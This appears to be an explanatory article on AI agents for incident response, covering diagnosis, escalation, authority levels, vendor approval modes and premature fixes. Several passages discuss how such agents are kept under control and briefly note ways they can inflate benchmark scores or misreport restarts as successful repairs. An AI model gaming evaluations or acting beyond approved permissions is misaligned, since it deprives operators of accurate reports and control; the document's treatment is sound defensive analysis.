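# Automated incident response by AI agents: diagnosis before action, escalation timers and premature fixes

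## What happens when a live service breaks, and what an agent may do about it

Automated incident response uses software to find out why a live computer service has failed, restore it, and call for human help when the software cannot do so. Companies that run large online services have long given this work to on-call engineers, who answer alerts during assigned shifts. AI agents built on large language models now do part of it. They read the records an engineer would read, propose explanations, and in a few cases change the live system themselves. Researchers classify such tools as AIOps (artificial intelligence for IT operations). The tools support site reliability engineering (SRE), a discipline that began at Google more than twenty years ago.

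### One incident, from alert to review

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, briefly describes a payment service that slows down after a release. The version below keeps the survey's chain of causes and adds invented times and details.

At 14:00 an online shop releases a new version of its payment service. The new version keeps recent records in a cache in memory so that it can query the database less often, but nobody has set a limit on the cache's size. As memory fills up, the program has to pause more and more often to reclaim it, so payments slow down and customers abandon their orders. The checkout service also retries requests that time out, which adds to the load on the payment service.

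At 15:10 an alert fires, an automatic message that a measured value of a running system has crossed a set limit. Here the value is latency, the time a service takes to answer a request. The limit comes from the shop's service-level objective, its own performance target, which is 99% of payments within one second. A limit on average latency could have triggered the alert later. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter in the decade-old first edition of the company's *Site Reliability Engineering* handbook, gives the example of a service that answers in 100 milliseconds on average while 1% of its requests take five seconds. The incident, a period in which a service fails its users or credibly threatens to, began some time before the alert.

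The alert pages the on-call engineer, which means it contacts her immediately by phone or app, at any hour. Google treats paging as something to use sparingly, and warns that people who receive too many pages start to skim or ignore them, including pages about real problems.

Her first job is triage, which means deciding whether the alert is real, how serious it is and who should handle it. This can be difficult because one fault can set off alerts in every service that depends on the faulty one, and the most alarming readings may come from one of those dependent services. In the shop, checkout logs thousands of failures while the payment service only looks slow. If triage sends the incident to the checkout team, that team will search healthy code. The failed checkouts and the slow payments are both symptoms, the visible signs of a fault, and the abandoned orders are the impact. These labels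 depend on who is looking, since the checkout team would call the slow payments a cause and the payment team would call them a symptom.

To find the cause, the engineer reads telemetry, the records a system emits about itself: metrics (numbers over time), logs (event messages) and traces (the path of one request). The traces show that the delay is inside the payment service. Researchers call finding the location of a fault localisation, and it doesn't explain how the fault arises. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, another chapter of the handbook, describes the rest of diagnosis as repeatedly listing possible causes and looking for observations that would rule some of them out. Here, the number of new orders is flat, which rules out a rush of customers, and the database's own timings are normal, which rules out a slow database.

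The remaining possible cause is the release. Google recommends looking early at whatever changed last, since a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it. This rule of thumb can fail. In one case from the same chapter, an application's latency rose nearly tenfold and its processor time almost quadrupled on a Saturday, days after the last change to software or configuration. So the engineer at the shop looks for stronger evidence than timing, and she finds that memory use is climbing on every server except the two that still run the old version, where it is level.

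She now has the root cause, which is the earliest condition in the causal chain that an operator could have acted on. Here, it is the release with its unlimited cache. An incident may have several root causes. Google's handbook defines the term slightly differently, as a defect whose repair gives confidence that the failure will not recur in the same way. By that definition, the missing test that should have caught the cache is also a root cause.

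Mitigation is an action that restores service, whether or not it removes the root cause. Suppose the engineer had restarted the payment servers at 15:15. Memory would have emptied, payments would have sped up, the alert would have cleared, and about an hour later the slowdown would have returned. The restart would also have erased the contents of memory, which showed what was filling it. This would have been a premature fix, a change made to a live system before the evidence supports the diagnosis behind it. A diagnostics-first procedure guards against this by requiring the responder to collect and record a specified set of evidence before changing anything. Google tells its engineers to get a badly failing service working before they look for the root cause, and to save evidence such as logs along the way. People disagree about how far this conflicts with the diagnostics-first rule.

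Collecting evidence has its own risks. Turning on detailed logging to study a slow service can slow it further and leave the engineer unsure whether the fault or the logging is the cause.

After the diagnosis, she orders a rollback, which returns the payment service to its earlier version. Zhao and colleagues count recovery as complete only when latency is back within the objective and the queues of waiting work have returned to an acceptable length. A rollback command can run without an error message even if neither condition has been met. A programmer later makes the lasting repair by adding a limit to the cache and releasing the corrected version.

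A team keeps a runbook, a set of written steps, for known kinds of alert, but the runbook may be out of date or not cover the problem. The responder's remaining option is then to escalate, which means passing the incident and the evidence so far to a person or team with more knowledge or authority. An escalation timer requires the responder to do this if no cause has been verified within a set time.

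Once service is back, the team writes a review, usually called a postmortem, of what went wrong, how they traced it and how to prevent a repeat. In the shop's case, the review might lead to a test that catches caches with no size limit, an alert on memory growth and a better runbook.

### From alert rules to "AI SRE"

Alert rules with fixed limits automated the start of this sequence, and repair scripts then automated some of the mitigation. By 2009 Google had a program that switched its advertising databases to a standby copy in under 30 seconds 95% of the time, a job that had taken people 30 to 90 minutes. In 2011 Facebook introduced FBAR (Facebook Auto-Remediation), which takes faulty servers out of service and sends repair requests to data-centre staff. Such scripts depend on their authors' assumptions. One Google program treated any machine with an unused first disk as empty, so it wiped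 a multi-petabyte storage cluster in which engineers had deliberately left that disk idle. The data survived in live copies elsewhere.

Statistical anomaly detection added learned patterns of normal behaviour to the fixed limits, and Facebook fed the resulting alerts into FBAR, according to the engineering conference @Scale (2021). Language-model agents came next, and vendors sell them as "AI SRE". The research firm Gartner has published a market guide to these tools and forecasts that 85% of enterprises will use them by 2029, up from less than 5% in 2025, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Gartner names Komodor key vendor in AI SRE tooling* (2026). Vendors' claims deserve caution. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that the company NeuBird uses its agent as incident commander, but the performance figures come from a NeuBird executive, interviewed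 by a paid media partner of the event's host. The older tools also remain in use. Malesevic and Heiser, in the Google blog post *AI in SRE*, state the principle that conventional automation that already works does not need replacing.

### What makes a tool an agent

An agent here is a language model that chooses its next query or action based on what it has just seen. A script attached to the latency alert would restart the payment servers whatever the reason for the delay. An agent might instead request traces, find the delay in the payment service, look up recent releases, and then compare memory use on the old and new versions. If the order count had jumped, it could have investigated capacity instead. It can also stop and escalate when the evidence does not show which of the remaining explanations is correct.

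Zhao and colleagues call a system agentic if it meets at least two of four criteria: it has an explicit operational goal, it keeps a lasting record of its investigation or hypotheses, it repeatedly chooses observations or tools, and it uses new evidence to decide whether to stop, escalate or act. A language model that only summarises the data a fixed program supplies does not qualify, however fluent its prose.

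They also write the agent's choice at step *t* as a formula:

dₜ ~ π(Bₜ, O₀:ₜ, Gₜ, Kₜ, T, P)

Here dₜ is the decision, which may be a query, a test, an action, an escalation or a stop. The agent's decision rule, π, uses the candidate causes the agent is weighing (B), everything it has observed so far (O), the map of which services depend on which (G), stored knowledge such as runbooks (K), the available tools (T) and the permissions in force (P). The sign ~ means that the rule assigns probabilities to decisions, so the same evidence can lead to different decisions. If the decision is an action, it must be one that is permitted without a new human decision. Evidence that makes the agent surer of its diagnosis cannot expand the set of permitted actions.

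### How much an agent may do

That set determines an agent's authority level, which is the strongest action it may take without a new human decision. Zhao and colleagues distinguish five levels, and the table applies them to the payment incident.

| Level | What the system may do in the payment incident | What people do, and the minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Rank the shop's services by how abnormal their supplied data look | People interpret and act. The data must be valid and the scores calibrated, so that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. |
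| L1, copilot | Summarise the alert, retrieve similar incidents, recommend a rollback | People select the evidence and carry out every step. The advice must cite its sources and state its uncertainty. |
| L2, read-only investigator | Choose its own queries, from traces to releases to memory use | People approve the conclusion and all changes. The tools can only read; the system has query budgets, an audit record and a rule for stopping. |
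| L3, supervised operator | Prepare the rollback and run it after explicit approval | People authorise the change. The system checks preconditions, shows a preview and has a way to undo the change. |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Detect the slowdown, investigate and roll back alone, if policy already allows that reversible action | People set the policy and review exceptions. The system has strict limits on its actions, trials on a small part of the service (canaries), checks on the result and a kill switch. |

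An agent's level on this scale depends on what it is allowed to do, not on how capable it is, so upgrading its model does not raise its level. A simple controller that may restart one kind of server on its own ranks above a highly capable agent with read-only access.

Other scales use similar labels for different things. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, uses L2 for a system that carries out changes after a person approves them, which is L3 in the table. Its L3 system acts alone in well-defined cases. Its L4 system would devise and revise whole sequences of actions for incidents that no simple playbook covers, which goes beyond anything in the table. *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) ranks tools by what the model produces, from answers to questions, through recommended commands and scripts, to automatic execution. A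 buyer therefore can't tell much from a vendor's claim of "level 2 autonomy" without knowing which scale the vendor is using.

An agent can also have different levels of autonomy in different situations. Google's AI Operator agent needs human approval for critical operations but acts alone on minor incidents. A separate control program sits between the agent and the live system, and it changes a request to act alone into a request for human approval when the risk looks high.

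### What a test can establish

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), another review, mainly examines whether the evidence that agents are safe keeps pace with the authority they are given. Zhao and colleagues grade that evidence from E0 to E4. E0 is an unvalidated design. E1 is a benchmark, a set of constructed or public test cases, often made by breaking a trial system on purpose; it can show which of two agents is more accurate on those cases. E2 replays a company's past incidents, so the failures are realistic, but the test has the benefit of hindsight. E3 is a deployment or a user study, which shows that engineers use the tool but not whether services recover any sooner. E4 is a preplanned comparison in live production that measures both recovery and harm, and it is the only grade that establishes an outcome. Of the 22 language-model systems they audited, two could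 make changes on their own, and neither had E4 evidence.

The evidence grade applies only to the part of the agent that was tested. If a company has run an agent's data collector in production for a year but has tested the agent's diagnoses only on old records, the evidence for the diagnoses is still only offline.

Benchmarks are much cheaper to run than production trials, but a high score doesn't guarantee that an agent will handle real incidents well. Most benchmarks assume one injected fault and a known list of candidates. Real incidents may build up gradually, overlap with other faults, or start with an outside supplier that isn't on the list. Scoring only the final answer also rewards guessing. If the payment service is at fault, an agent that blames it out of habit scores as well as one that traced the memory growth. An agent can also raise its success rate by attempting only the easy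 cases and leaving the rest to people, which readers can't detect unless the testers report how many cases it declined.

A more basic gap is that many diagnosis benchmarks consist of stored records, which the agent's actions can't change. In production, a restart changes both the system and the evidence for the next decision. Suppose an agent names the right cause in 90 of 100 stored incidents. At L1, engineers would waste some time checking the ten wrong diagnoses. At L4, the agent could make ten changes to a live service based on those diagnoses, and the 90% score doesn't measure whether the changes would be harmless, delay recovery or spread the failure.

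Zhao and colleagues therefore require several steps between the benchmark and unrestricted action. After replaying old incidents, the agent works in a sandbox, a controlled copy of the service where its mistakes do no harm. It then runs in shadow mode, investigating live incidents without the power to change anything. After that, it can take narrow, reversible actions on a small part of the real service. Passing one step is not evidence that the agent will pass the next. If the telemetry changes or unsupported actions become more frequent, Zhao and colleagues would return the agent to shadow mode until it requalifies for its permissions.

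## What the written procedures tell an agent to do, step by step

AI agents that investigate incidents work from written instructions, many of which are public. Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes documentation for its AWS DevOps Agent, and Microsoft does the same for Azure SRE Agent. Customers add their own runbooks and instruction files. The sequence below combines these documents with Google's SRE handbook and the agent design that Zhao and colleagues drew from the research literature. All of these sources prescribe what an agent should do, but they are not evidence that agents comply or that services recover sooner. Experiments are needed to test whether written procedures improve an agent's diagnoses.

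### Before anything changes

The agent first confirms that the alert is real by comparing it with a second source. If the monitoring system reports full memory but the server's own process list shows plenty free, the fault is in the monitoring, and a restart would interrupt a healthy service. The agent also checks whether the same fault is already under investigation. AWS's user guide to its agent (2026) describes a triage stage that compares each new incident with active investigations from a recent window, typically 20 minutes, by component, region and timing. The agent then links the incident to one of these investigations or opens a new one. This avoids duplicate work, but a wrong link can hide a separate fault in an existing investigation, so engineers can undo links.

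The agent then measures who is affected and how badly, to avoid a fix that does more harm than the fault. Microsoft gives a sample request to restart a slow web application, with a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. That downtime matters little if most customers already can't log in, but it may be worse than the fault if the only symptom is a change on a graph. AWS's agent uses a map of dependencies to work out which services a fault could reach, but it needs request records to see which users the fault has reached.

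Next, the agent saves whatever a restart would erase. Zhao and colleagues point out that reasoning cannot recover information that nobody observed. The agent copies the logs, because a restart can discard log files inside a container. It also lists the running processes and open connections and asks for a memory dump, a copy of what the program holds in memory. A person may need to approve the dump, because taking one can freeze the program for a while and the file may contain customers' personal data. AWS says its agent does not filter out such data when it summarises what it has gathered.

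A list of recent changes makes it harder to overlook the trigger. It should cover configuration, traffic, scheduled jobs and outside suppliers as well as software releases, and it should start before the first symptom, which may have appeared hours before the alert. AWS's agent can look up deployments and code changes if the AWS customer has connected the relevant tools, but those records may not show that a user has started using the service differently.

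The agent now writes down several possible causes and, under each, the evidence for and against it. Zhao and colleagues want it to keep this record so that it doesn't base every later query on an early, plausible explanation. They also want it to separate observed facts, each with a source and a time interval, from its own inferences. The agent should be just as careful with past incidents, because a fix that worked last year can be unsafe once the system has changed.

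The agent chooses between the causes by running the query whose expected result differs most from one cause to another. An agent that suspects the database can find plenty of records that fit a slow database, but most of them would look the same if the network were slow. Collecting more of these records makes the agent more confident without making it more likely to be right. If no query can distinguish the causes, the agent should request a new measurement or report that the evidence does not identify the cause.

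The agent's report states the likely cause, its confidence and the gaps in the evidence, so that readers don't mistake a well-written guess for a finding. The Slack app directory listing for AWS's agent warns that the agent's output might be inaccurate or incomplete and that users should verify it before acting. They can do that faster if they know which parts the agent couldn't check.

### The proposal and the handover

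Each proposed action needs preconditions, a check for success and a way to undo it. AWS says its agent's mitigation plans include actions to resolve the incident, validate success and revert the changes if needed. Stakpak's *AWS DevOps Agent Review* (2026), a software vendor's trial of the product, shows one such plan, which updates a container image, corrects a liveness probe (an automatic health check) and raises resource limits. The operator has to check the server, connect to it and confirm that the services are still failing before making any of these changes.

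Preconditions like these keep an agent from applying a fix to a system that has recovered or changed since the diagnosis. The success check keeps it from mistaking a completed command for a recovered service. A recovery plan prepared in advance means nobody has to improvise a second change while the first is going wrong. AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes*, part of its general engineering guidance, calls for such a plan to be ready for every change, whoever makes it.

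If the agent can't finish the job, it hands over its evidence so that the next person doesn't have to start again or repeat a failed test. AWS's agent can give AWS support engineers its investigation log, which includes the telemetry it analysed, recent changes, a timeline and its recommended actions. In the process AWS describes, a person has to start this handover by choosing "Ask for human support", so an agent that should call for help after a fixed time needs a separate rule. Customers on the Basic support plan can't use the handover for technical cases.

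### An instruction file and one alert

Customers can give AWS's agent their own procedures as "skills", folders that each contain a text file named SKILL.md. The user guide gives a complete example for slow databases. The agent first looks for alarms, such as more than 80% of the permitted connections in use or read latency above 20 milliseconds. It then examines the past hour's connections, finds the most demanding queries and writes a summary with the database's status, a root-cause hypothesis with supporting metrics, and ranked remedies. The example does not require a second hypothesis or evidence against the first, and it has no step for checking recent changes, saving evidence or reversing a remedy.

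The file below uses the same format and adds those steps. It is an illustration, not a vendor's file.

The `memory-alert-investigation` skill applies when an alert reports high or rising memory on a production web service. The agent must change nothing until it has recorded steps 1 to 7. If users cannot use the service, the agent must page the on-call engineer immediately, then continue.

1. Confirm the alert with a reading taken on the server itself.
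2. Record how many requests fail or run slowly, and whose they are.
3. Copy logs, process list and open connections to outside storage.
   Ask the on-call engineer to approve a memory dump.
4. List releases, configuration changes, scheduled jobs and traffic
   changes from 24 hours before memory began to rise.
5. Write down at least three possible causes. Under each, list the
   evidence for it and the evidence against it.
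6. Run the read-only query whose result would differ most between
   the causes. Update step 5. Repeat until one cause stands out or
   the time limit expires.
7. State the cause, your confidence and what you could not check.
8. Propose one action, with preconditions, a success check and a
   way to reverse it. Wait for approval.
9. If no cause stands out, or the action fails its check, hand over
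   everything recorded so far.
```

Microsoft describes an alert that would trigger this file. At 3:47 a.m. a paging service reports high memory use on a web application called prod-api. Azure SRE Agent finds memory use at 94% and climbing since 1:30, no recent deployments, and a record that a restart resolved a similar problem on 15 January. It proposes a restart, a person approves it, memory use falls to 42%, and the agent reports the incident as resolved. The example doesn't include a memory dump or explain why memory use grew. A restart frees memory regardless of what filled it, so the drop to 42% doesn't show what caused the problem.

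With the file in use, the same night might go as follows, though the details from here on are invented. A reading on the server confirms the alert. Under 1% of requests are failing, all of them report downloads, so there is time to investigate. The agent copies the logs, and the on-call engineer approves a dump. The list of changes includes no release, but it does include a large customer's scheduled data export, which ran for the first time at 1:25.

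The agent writes down three possible causes: a rise in traffic, the export, and a leak, meaning memory that the program allocates for ordinary requests and never releases. Traffic was flat, which rules out a rise in traffic. The January incident happened before the export existed, which favours a leak. The time when memory use began to rise favours the export. Suppose the agent judges the leak three times as likely as the export.

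Measuring total memory again wouldn't help, since both explanations predict that it is high. But the export runs in batches with five-minute pauses. If it is to blame, memory should climb during the batches and stay level in the pauses, whereas a leak should fill memory steadily. The agent plots memory minute by minute and finds the steps. If that pattern has a probability of 0.9 under the export explanation and 0.1 under the leak, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of those probabilities:

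odds of export to leak = 1/3 × 0.9/0.1 = 3

The export is now three times as likely as the leak, which gives it a probability of 75% if these are the only possible causes. The dump then shows that rows from the export occupy most of the memory. The agent reports with high confidence that the export is the cause. It also reports that it doesn't know why the program keeps the rows and that the January incident remains unexplained.

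The agent proposes to suspend the export and restart the application. The preconditions are that the dump is safely stored and the export is still running. Success means memory stays below 60% for an hour and downloads work again. The engineer can undo the suspension by putting the export back on its schedule, but nobody can undo the restart, so the dump had to come first. A restart alone, as in the payment incident, would have helped only until the export ran again the next night.

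### Which steps the software enforces

The rule at the top of the file, to change nothing before recording the evidence, is only a written instruction. A language model may misread it, lose track of it in a long investigation or decide that the case is an exception. AWS's agent may not even open the file, because it uses a skill's description to judge whether the skill is relevant, and AWS warns that a vague description can cause the agent to skip it. A limit enforced by software doesn't depend on the model's judgement, because a separate program blocks the command.

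The simplest such limit is read-only credentials, which prevent an agent from restarting a server too early. AWS has advised customers to grant its agent only read permissions, and AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent* describes view-only access to Kubernetes, the system many companies use to run containers. Until August 2026, the agent's own tools could open tickets and support cases but not alter a customer's resources. AWS cautioned that tools customers connect themselves may lack the same controls.

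According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, customers choose read-only or "Privileged" access when they create an agent. To make a change, a read-only agent must get temporary permissions for that operation from an administrator, even in the mode that otherwise lets it act without approval.

Separating investigation from mitigation is a weaker control than it may appear. AWS lets customers assign a skill to the triage, root-cause or mitigation agent, which keeps repair instructions away from an agent that is still diagnosing. But AWS presents this as a way to save space in the model's input and improve its focus, not as a barrier. On its developer blog, AWS also describes a stricter design in which a second agent, Kiro, starts work only after DevOps Agent has completed a mitigation analysis. Kiro writes the fix and opens a pull request, a proposed code change for a person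 to review, and approval triggers deployment. Software enforces this order, but it can check only that an analysis exists, not that it is correct. A person has to be involved only at the pull request, after the fix has been written.

Approval modes apply to agents that can make changes, which AWS's agent has been able to do since 25 August 2026, according to Takayama's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (2026). Customers can attach AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), which allows almost everything outside identity and account management. These permissions are only an upper limit. The agent pauses for approval before each change and, according to AWS documentation quoted by Takayama, gets temporary credentials limited to the operation and resources the operator approved. It refuses to delete resources even with approval. In Takayama's trial, it added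 a missing network route once Takayama had approved the change, but it couldn't restore a missing firewall rule because that operation wasn't on AWS's list of supported actions. Some approvals may cover more than a single operation, since AWS's *ApprovalAction*, a page for programmers, gives "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader" as example button labels.

Azure SRE Agent has a Review mode, in which it asks before acting, and an Autonomous mode, in which it acts and then reports. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes the approval gates for Azure infrastructure operations as "system-enforced". These gates don't cover emails, Microsoft Teams posts or queries to outside data sources, which depend on the model's reasoning and the customer's written instructions. Customers who want firm limits on these actions have to add tool policies or hooks, which run a check before or after the agent uses a particular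 tool. In both modes, the software blocks commands that delete resources and all commands to Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys. Microsoft lists granting access rights among the commands the agent can run if its own permissions allow, but the AWS policy rules this out.

Microsoft has changed its account of whether Azure SRE Agent needs approval by default. In the October 2025 edition of *What's New in Azure SRE Agent*, it said that by default the agent never changes Azure resources without explicit human approval. Its current page on run modes also calls Review the default, but a table on the same page lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans, the settings that govern how the agent handles alerts. The agent-wide setting, which starts as Review, applies only when a plan doesn't set its own mode. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, and two to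 four weeks of watching the agent's proposals before switching any trigger to Autonomous. A customer who assumes that Review is also the default for these plans could end up with an agent that restarts production servers without asking.

As documented, neither Microsoft's nor AWS's approval step requires anyone to have saved a memory dump or considered a second hypothesis. In Microsoft's example, the Approve button appears beneath three short lines of evidence, and clicking it is enough to approve the action. A customer could probably write an Azure hook that blocks a restart until a dump file exists, but it would be much harder to write one that checks whether the agent took its alternative explanations seriously. A person has to read the record to judge that. AWS says its agent logs every reasoning step and action in a journal that the agent cannot alter afterwards. A reviewer can use the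 journal to find skipped steps, though usually only after the restart.

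## When an early fix helps and when it does harm

Under the memory-alert file above, an agent may not change anything until it has recorded seven steps of evidence. In a handbook it has since completely rewritten, Google gives its engineers advice that sounds like the opposite. It warns that a responder's first impulse in a major outage may be to hunt for the root cause, and tells her to "Ignore that instinct!" She should first get the system working as well as it can, perhaps by moving traffic away from broken servers, rejecting requests or switching off parts of the service. Google compares this to teaching new pilots to keep the aircraft flying before they troubleshoot.

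Google's advice and a diagnostics-first procedure conflict less than they seem to. Google's advice covers major outages and postpones only the search for the root cause. Responders can still save logs as they work, and elsewhere in the handbook, in Google's *Practices*, the company warns them not to give in to adrenalin and improvise. A diagnostics-first procedure usually covers incidents of every size and requires only enough evidence to justify a change, which may be much less than a full explanation.

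The memory-alert file and Google's advice still conflict when the whole service is down. An agent that follows the file will page the on-call engineer and then go on copying logs and listing hypotheses, while a responder who follows Google's advice would already have moved the traffic.

### Why responders act early

Hochstein (2026), a reliability engineer, argues in *Dear researchers* that incident response differs from debugging. A programmer debugging a system wants to find the source of a fault and remove it for good, whereas a responder wants to get the system healthy again as soon as possible. Responders therefore undo recent changes on much weaker evidence than a programmer would accept. They also take steps that address no particular cause, such as adding servers or blocking one type of traffic.

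His main example is an outage at the social network Bluesky in April 2026. A new internal service was sending requests that each listed 15,000 to 20,000 items, and every item opened its own network connection. The servers ran out of ports, the numbered endpoints that connections need. The program then wrote a flood of error messages to disk, which tied up more and more of the operating system's threads and used up memory until the operating system killed the program. Bluesky wrongly blamed an outside provider on its status page because an engineer had measured lost network traffic on the way to the data centre. Before finding the real cause, the engineers changed the program to pick a random local address for each connection. This made many more combinations of address and port available, and the service recovered. They removed the workaround after repairing the underlying fault.

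The Bluesky engineers didn't know why the ports were running out, but their fix makes sense only if they knew about the shortage. Many successful early fixes probably depend on a similar partial diagnosis.

Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, recommends preparing such fixes in advance. A generic mitigation is an action that helps in many kinds of outage and that a responder can use without fully understanding the one at hand. Mace lists seven:

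- rolling back the software
- rolling back the data
- degrading the service so that it does less work
- adding capacity
- blocking a harmful query or user
- draining, which means moving traffic to another location
- quarantining the part of the workload that sets off the fault

She argues that users stop suffering when someone mitigates the outage, not when someone explains it. Teams find it very hard to speed up diagnosis, but they can build and rehearse a mitigation beforehand. Increment's *What happens when the pager goes off?* describes a similar approach, in which engineers mitigate an incident before they look for its root cause.

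Mace also concedes that none of the seven works without some understanding of the failure. Suppose a new release causes errors in one location and the responder drains traffic from that location. If the release is still spreading, the same errors will appear half an hour later in the location that now carries the traffic. The responder has to know what kind of failure this is, even if she doesn't know which line of code is at fault.

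Microsoft's records give some idea of how often responders restore service without repairing the fault. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) covers 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams, and Satarin (2023) reports its figures in a talk of the same name. Rollbacks ended 22.4% of the incidents, infrastructure changes 21.1%, external fixes 15.8% and ad hoc fixes 11.8%, while 7.9% were transient. Configuration fixes ended 13.2% and code fixes 7.9%, so about 79% ended without either.

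Wang, Bansal and colleagues give a different version of this result in *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, published by Microsoft. They apply the "nearly 80%" only to incidents caused by code or configuration bugs. The breakdown doesn't establish that, because the 79% covers all 152 incidents. Such bugs caused about 60 of the incidents, and code or configuration fixes ended 32. If all 32 were among those 60, only 28 of the 60, or 47%, ended without such a fix. The true share may be higher, because some of the fixes may have ended incidents with other causes. For comparison, Colyer (2019), in *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, summarises a study of Microsoft's Azure cloud in which responders resolved 56% of software-bug incidents without patching the code.

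These figures don't show that responders acted before they knew the cause. An engineer may trace a fault to a single line and still choose a rollback because it is quicker than writing a fix. Excluding external fixes and transient incidents lowers the 79% to 55%. Satarin also reports that rollbacks restored service much faster than manual fixes to code and configuration, but the incidents that needed a manual fix may have been harder. The sample leaves out the roughly 35% of incidents that had no complete postmortem.

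One finding does support Mace's case for preparation. In about 30% of the Teams incidents, poor documentation, weak procedures or manual deployment steps delayed mitigation even after responders had identified the cause, so a faster diagnosis would not have removed those delays.

*An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems* (Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in more recent incidents at Microsoft. It examined 156 severe incidents on a platform that runs language models, from April to June 2025. Responders ended 44 with an urgent change to code or configuration, 15 by adding capacity, 14 with a restart, 7 by rerouting traffic and 1 by deleting a faulty deployment. The other 75, almost half, needed only monitoring, although a person still had to confirm that. An agent that restarted servers in all 75 would have interrupted systems that were about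 to recover anyway, and its log would probably have recorded the restarts as successful repairs.

### How early fixes do harm

Restarting the shop's payment servers would have destroyed evidence, and other quick fixes can do the same. Emptying a blocked queue, for example, can delete the message that blocked it. In *Mitigate and roll back safely*, Copes therefore recommends the smallest reversible action that reduces the harm to users and preserves the evidence. Switching off one feature is better than rolling back a release that contained ten unrelated changes, because it disrupts less and, if service returns, leaves the engineers with only one possible cause to investigate.

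An early fix can also hide the symptom but leave the fault in place. Once the alert clears, the team has less reason to keep looking. The incident record may then list a restart as the solution, and an agent may later treat that record as evidence. Microsoft's prod-api example depends on such a record. If the memory fault was the same both times, the January "resolution" only postponed the second alert.

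Sometimes a responder fixes the wrong service, such as the shop's checkout service, which logged the failures but did not cause them. A responder who picks the right service can still act at the wrong level. In Kubernetes, a pod is one running copy of a program, and a controller creates pods from a template. If the template contains a bad memory limit, deleting a failing pod doesn't fix the problem, because the controller replaces it with another that has the same limit. A responder can also roll back the wrong machines. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital increased its losses by removing new code from the servers on which it worked.

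The effects of several fixes made in quick succession are hard to separate. Suppose an agent restarts a service, doubles its memory and rolls back a release within five minutes, and the errors stop. The team can't tell which change helped, so it must either keep all three or remove them one at a time and risk another outage. If the errors get worse, the team can't tell whether the original fault is spreading or one of the changes has added a second. Google gives the example of giving a process more processors, which may speed it up but can also expose dormant timing bugs. It advises engineers to make changes systematically and document them, so they can return to the earlier setup rather than run an "unknown hodge-podge configuration".

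The agent is also rarely the only program changing the system. Kubernetes controllers continually restore the state that engineers have declared, and autoscalers add or remove copies of a service as load changes. Suppose an agent cuts a service from 20 copies to 10 to spare an overloaded database. The remaining copies become busier, so two minutes later the autoscaler adds ten more. The agent doesn't detect this, so when it finds the database still overloaded, it drops a correct hypothesis. A second agent working on a related alert could cause the same confusion.

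### Overloads that sustain themselves

The most damaging mistakes involve overload that continues after its original cause has gone. Bronson and colleagues (2021) called these events metastable failures and introduced a framework for them in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) extended the framework and looked for real cases in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*.

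The framework has three states. In the stable state, load is low enough that the system recovers from a temporary overload without help. In the vulnerable state, the system works normally, but a large enough disturbance, called the trigger, can push it into metastable failure. The trigger may be a burst of traffic or a release that slows the servers. In metastable failure, the system stays overloaded and completes very little useful work even after the trigger has gone. A sustaining effect keeps it there, as the overload itself creates more work or reduces capacity. Retries are the most common example. Slow responses make clients repeat their requests, which slows responses further.

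This weakens the case for a rollback, the most familiar early fix. A rollback may remove the trigger, but the retries continue. Bronson and colleagues, as quoted by Brooker (2021), regard the feedback loop rather than the trigger as the root cause, since many triggers can start the same loop. Under the definition Zhao and colleagues use, the root cause might well be the faulty release. An agent could therefore correctly identify the release as the root cause under that definition, roll it back and leave the service as overloaded as before.

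Metastable failures appear in a small share of public incident reports, but they can be severe. Huang (2022) says that the team searched more than 600 reports and identified 21 cases. The published study adds one from Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. These include at least 4 of 15 major outages at AWS in a decade. Outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. Many reports lacked detail, so the researchers had to judge which cases qualified. Companies also tend to publish reports on their worst outages, so the sample can't show how common these failures are among everyday alerts.

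In over 55% of the cases, engineers recovered by directly reducing the load, for example by rejecting requests. Restarts ended some of the failures, but a rolling restart, in which operators restart servers one after another, triggered one in the Cassandra database. A restart can break the loop by clearing a backlog of requests that users have already abandoned, but it can also start one by emptying a full cache.

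Suppose a service receives 5,000 requests a second. Its cache answers 90% of them from memory, and the other 500 go to a database that can serve 1,000 a second. If *R* is the number of requests and *h* is the hit rate, the share that the cache answers, then

requests reaching the database = R × (1 − h)

The service can accept at most 1,000 / (1 − h) requests a second without overloading the database.

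| Hit rate | Requests reaching the database each second | Requests the service can accept each second |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | All 5,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | All 5,000, with nothing to spare |
| 50% | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| 0%, just after a restart | 5,000 | 1,000 |

Now a faulty release discards many of the cached records, and the hit rate falls to 50%. The database receives 2,500 requests a second, two and a half times what it can serve, and most of them time out. A request that times out puts nothing back in the cache, so the hit rate stays low even after the engineers roll back the release.

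Restarting the cache empties it, so all 5,000 requests a second then go to the database. The restart still seems sensible to a responder because the cache looks broken.

A better fix is to temporarily turn away a little over 3,000 requests a second. Half of the remaining 2,000 or so miss the cache, which is just few enough for the database to answer, and each answer is added to the cache. As the hit rate rises, the engineers can admit more traffic, and at 80% or above they can admit all of it. After a restart, they would have to begin by turning away more than 4,000 requests a second.

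Rejecting requests is an early fix that Google recommends. The responder can do it without knowing what emptied the cache, as long as she knows that the database is overloaded and that the cache can refill only from the database. Huang and colleagues warn that engineers who change code or configuration without understanding a metastable failure can make it worse and lead to later incidents.

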